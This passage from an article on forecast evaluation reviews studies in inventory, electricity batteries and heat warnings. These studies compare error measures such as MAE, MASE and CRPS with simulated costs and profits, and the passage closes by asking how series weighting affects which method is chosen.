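Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, simulated the demand as well as the stock. In their model, four dealers maintain fleets of lorries. Each part fails at random, with a probability that depends on its age, the season and how hard the lorry works, and each failure creates demand for a new part. They created 48 scenarios by varying fleet size, part lifetime and the way fleets grow. They fitted seven forecasting methods to two years of demand and used them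 to forecast the third. A second program then simulated the dealers' stock for that year and added up the costs of storage, orders, transport, rush orders and poor service.

| | MAE | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.43 | 750,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 820,000 |
| Support vector regression | 0.50 | 840,000 |
| Syntetos-Boylan method | 0.51 | 780,000 |
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 740,000 |
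| ARIMA | 0.53 | 750,000 |
| TSB method | 0.57 | 780,000 |

Croston's method (1972), which forecasts the size of each demand and the time between demands separately, had a mean absolute error (MAE) 21% higher than XGBoost's but led to 10% lower costs. XGBoost and the random forest, both built from decision trees, had the same MAE, but their costs differed by 70,000.

Within a single scenario, the correlation between a method's error and its cost averaged −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for root mean squared error, so knowing which method had the lower error was almost no help in finding the cheaper one. A company choosing a method has only one fleet, so the comparison within a scenario is the relevant one. Charting all the scenarios together would mislead, because larger fleets have both larger errors and higher costs, which makes cost seem to rise with MAE.

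All the parts have the same price, unit cost and delivery time, so an error of one part counts the same in every series, both in the MAE and in the costs. The disagreement between them must come from how errors turn into costs within a series. Fukuhara and colleagues tuned every method to minimise MAE, and for a part that dealers seldom need, the best forecast by MAE is zero. The stock program adds a safety stock to the forecast, assuming that errors are normally distributed around it, so forecasts that are too low would cause rush orders. This plausibly explains XGBoost's costs, but nobody has tested it, and the random forest was tuned the same way and its costs stayed low.

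The totals are published to two significant digits with no margin of error, so the difference between 740,000 and 750,000 means little, though the difference between 740,000 and 820,000 is harder to dismiss.

### Forecasts that jump about

An error measure compares forecasts with outcomes. It takes no account of how much a forecast changes from one month to the next, yet such changes also cost money. Under an order-up-to policy with a constant safety stock,

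order this month = demand this month + (new forecast for the delivery period − last month's forecast for it)

Suppose a firm sells 100 units a month and its forecast for the next three months rises from 300 to 360. It orders 160 units. If the forecast falls back to 300 a month later, it orders 40. The orders its supplier receives vary widely even though sales are constant, which operations researchers call the *bullwhip effect*.

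Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, included these swings in their comparison. They applied 11 methods to 334 monthly industrial series from the M3 competition, moved the forecast origin forward month by month, and simulated delivery times of up to 12 months and target service levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. Their inventory score combines the variance of orders, the cost of holding stock and the service level achieved. They divide each measure by its average across the methods, so that none dominates because of its units, and take the root mean square of the three results.

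The rankings by this score and by MASE have a rank correlation of 0.78. The naive forecast, Holt's method and Holt-Winters were the worst three methods on both. Among the other eight methods, the rank correlation falls to 0.52. MASE was useful for identifying the methods to avoid but less useful for ordering the rest, as with the M5 leaders and the close models on public leaderboards.

ETS, which chooses automatically among exponential smoothing models, came third by MASE and seventh by inventory score. MAPA, which averages forecasts made from monthly, two-monthly and longer totals, came second by MASE and first by inventory score. Its forecasts were also steadier. When deliveries took 12 months, the variance of the monthly change in the forecast was 11 times the variance of demand for MAPA, 29 times for ETS and 88 times for the naive forecast.

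Petropoulos and colleagues gave orders, stock and service equal weight, then tried 1,000 other weightings in which each had between 20% and 50%. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. But they had no figures for what swings in orders cost suppliers, so a firm whose supplier doesn't mind the swings should give them much less weight.

### Tuning a method to the stock instead of the error

If error is a poor guide to cost, forecasters could set up their models to minimise cost directly. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, tried this on 229 household and hygiene products from a British manufacturer. They used simple exponential smoothing, which corrects its forecast every week by a fixed share of the latest error. Software usually picks the share that gives the smallest squared errors on past data. Kourentzes and colleagues instead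 simulated inventory on the past data and picked the share that brought the service level closest to its target. They tested the results on the last 52 weeks.

| Change compared with the usual tuning | Deliveries take 3 weeks | Deliveries take 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Error per week | 3% to 6% larger | 1% to 2% larger |
| Error in total demand over the delivery time | 9% to 16% larger | 3% to 9% larger |
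| Average bias | 32% to 62% smaller | 25% to 53% smaller |

The ranges cover target service levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The stock-tuned forecasts were less accurate by both measures, but they came closer to the target service level and left less demand unmet for a given amount of stock.

One product that Kourentzes and colleagues examined shows how this can happen. The usual tuning corrected the forecast by 3.3% of each error, and the stock-based tuning by 35.6%. If demand shifts to a new level, the usual tuning closes only 28% of the gap in ten weeks, while the stock-based tuning closes 99%. The usual tuning gives steadier forecasts and smaller errors as long as demand stays level. After a shift, its forecasts are wrong in the same direction for months, and a safety stock that covers ordinary ups and downs runs out.

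The faster model also requires more safety stock, because in the formula that Kourentzes and colleagues use, a larger correction share means more uncertainty about demand over the delivery time. For this product and a three-week delivery time, raising the share from 3.3% to 35.6% increases the safety stock by at least a third. Part of the better service therefore comes from larger stocks, although the new tuning still performs better at equal stock.

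Cost-based tuning can also go wrong. Wang and colleagues combined their four methods into one forecast, choosing weights that minimised either DRPS or cost in the weeks or months before the test. The table gives the cost of the cost-tuned combination relative to the accuracy-tuned one.

| Cost of a missing unit (leftover = 1) | M5 series | Spare parts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% lower | 11.0% lower |
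| 9 | 1.7% lower | 1.9% lower |
| 19 | 2.6% lower | 2.5% higher |

For the spare parts at a ratio of 19, the forecast tuned for accuracy led to lower costs than the one tuned for cost. The tuning period was only six months. A stockkeeper who holds the 95% quantile should run short in one month out of 20, so about three quarters of the parts would have no shortage in six months. Past costs for those parts contain almost no information about shortages, which are the most expensive events. DRPS uses every month's demand to judge the whole distribution, so it can be the better guide when costly events are rare and the history is short.

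Wang and colleagues also varied the cost of a missing unit by up to 20% after fixing the weights, to simulate a company misjudging that cost. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. A company can therefore compare methods by cost without knowing exactly what a missing unit costs.

### Batteries and heat warnings

Outside inventory management, forecast error and financial results can be even less closely related. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, simulated using two batteries to buy German electricity when it is cheap and sell it later the same day. One battery takes an hour to charge fully, and the other takes three. The owner has to choose when to buy and sell a day ahead, from a forecast of the 24 hourly prices. The study produced 192 forecasts for 2020 to 2024 by varying the model, its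 settings and the length of its training history.

| Rank correlation with profit | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Root mean squared error | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Correlation of forecast and actual prices within the day | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Price lost by picking the wrong hours | −0.96 | −0.90 |

A perfect error measure would have a correlation of −1 with profit. A forecast that is €9 too high in every hour has a mean absolute error (MAE) of €9 but still shows which hours are best, because that depends only on the shape of the day's prices. In one example, two forecasts with the same MAE and root mean squared error led to profits of €24.68 and €0.16.

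The measure in the last row compares the actual prices in the hours when a forecast puts the day's lowest and highest price with the day's true extremes. This is close to the profit itself, so its high correlation with profit is no surprise. The correlation within the day is more interesting, because it needs no details of the battery and still tracks profit far better than MAE does. For the one-hour battery, its correlation with profit weakened to 0.26 towards the end of the period.

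In 2024 the one-hour battery earned €102.57 per megawatt-hour with the best of the 192 forecasts and €83.38 with the worst. Someone choosing by MAE would have been little more likely to get a forecast near the top in earnings than someone choosing at random.

In Raeth and Ludwig's frost experiment, which of two weather models led to lower costs depended on the temperature at which a crop dies. They ran a similar test for heat warnings, and the models' standard scores for midday temperature were again about equal. But for forecasts ten days ahead and users who act only in extreme heat, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 9% lower than the European weather centre's ensemble did.

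Raeth and Ludwig also measured how well each forecast predicted the user's costs. A city that sees a 20% chance of dangerous heat can work out what it expects to lose by doing nothing, and later compare this with what it did lose. The gap between the two matters to anyone who budgets from a forecast. For the extreme heat thresholds, it was up to 18% smaller for the machine-learning model than for the centre's ensemble, and the machine-learning model did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. Small differences are weaker evidence, though, because the study checked the ensemble against the centre's own analysis of the weather and the machine-learning model against a historical reconstruction.

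### Can a measure learn what matters?

When a company can't express its costs as a formula, it may still have records of forecasts, outcomes and profits. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, train a neural network on such records to build an error measure that agrees with the profits.

The network starts from CRPS and stretches the scale on which it measures outcomes. Suppose profits suffer mainly when demand is above 100. The network might then count every unit above 100 as three. An error between 70 and 90 still counts as 20, but one between 90 and 110 counts as 10 + 30 = 40. The network applies the same stretch to the forecast and the outcome and keeps larger amounts larger, so the true distribution still gets the best expected score. Gneiting showed that multiplying each error by the day's sales does not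 have this property. Shahroudi and colleagues prove which changes preserve it: an increasing stretch of the scale that reaches every value, followed by multiplying the score by a positive number and adding a constant.

They first tested the network on a stretch they had made up, and it recovered the stretch almost perfectly. They then turned to a fish wholesaler who decides each month how much tuna to buy and loses money on unsold fish. The monthly demand and prices come from a Japanese market. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau.

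| Agreement with profit on test data | CRPS | Learned measure |
|---|---|---|
| First subset | −0.22 | 0.70 |
| Second subset | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.73 |

On average, the share of pairs in the same order as profit rose from less than 60% to more than 85%. However, the pairs appear to compare individual test cases, and a month can be profitable because demand was high, whatever the forecast. The test is therefore only indirect evidence that the learned measure would rank competing forecasting methods correctly.

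Training the measure requires profits from enough past decisions, and a company that has those can often compare its methods by profit directly. The learned measure is most useful when a company wants to compare many forecasts quickly but each decision, such as scheduling a power system, takes a long time to compute. The measure responds only to amounts. In the tuna experiment, it didn't include the month's price, and Shahroudi and colleagues expect that adding the price would improve it. For the same reason, one learned stretch can't account for a missing carton of milk costing less than a missing dose of medicine.

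### None of these studies isolates the weighting of series

These experiments test whether error tracks cost, but none of them tests whether equal weighting of series chooses a more expensive method than weighting by cost. For that, unit costs would have to differ from series to series. In the inventory studies whose weights are clear, they don't:

| | How the accuracy measure weights series | How the simulated cost weights series |
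|---|---|---|
| Fukuhara and colleagues | Each unit of error equally | Each unit equally (one price for all parts) |
| Marik and colleagues | Each unit of error equally | Each unit equally (same costs for all products) |
| Wang and colleagues | By the size of errors in units | Each unit equally (same costs for all series) |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Each series equally (MASE) | Each series equally, relative to the average method |
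| Kourentzes and colleagues | Each item equally | Each item equally, relative to its average demand |

The first three studies assume that a unit costs the same everywhere, which suits MAE. The other two treat every series as equally important, which suits MASE. In each study the weights in the accuracy measure roughly match those in the cost, so the disagreements between error and cost come instead from unequal costs for shortage and excess, bias, unsteady forecasts and rounding. The battery owner faces a single market price. Theodorou and colleagues report how the results depend on cost ratios, delivery times and demand patterns, which is a separate question from how much weight each product gets.

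Weights could change Marik and colleagues' result, as an example based on their figures shows. Suppose half of the products are fresh, with a cost of €1 for each leftover unit and €2 for each missing unit, and the other half are tins, with costs of 10 cents and €1. Suppose also that each network's average errors are the same in both groups. Replacing the LSTM with the CNN then raises costs by 3 cents a day for each fresh product and lowers them by 1.3 cents for each tin, so the LSTM is cheaper overall. But a plain average of the two groups' pinball losses, each at its correct quantile level, favours the CNN, because it weights the groups equally even though errors on fresh products cost more.

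An experiment on weighting would change only the unit costs and keep the forecasts, the ordering rule and the shape of the costs fixed. Where a unit too many costs as much as a unit too few, the experiment doesn't need a simulation, because the cost is the cost-weighted MAE. Hewamalage and colleagues already had the leading M5 entries and Walmart's prices when they compared rankings. Scoring those entries by MAE times price would show how often MASE and MAE rank them differently from the dollar value of their errors.
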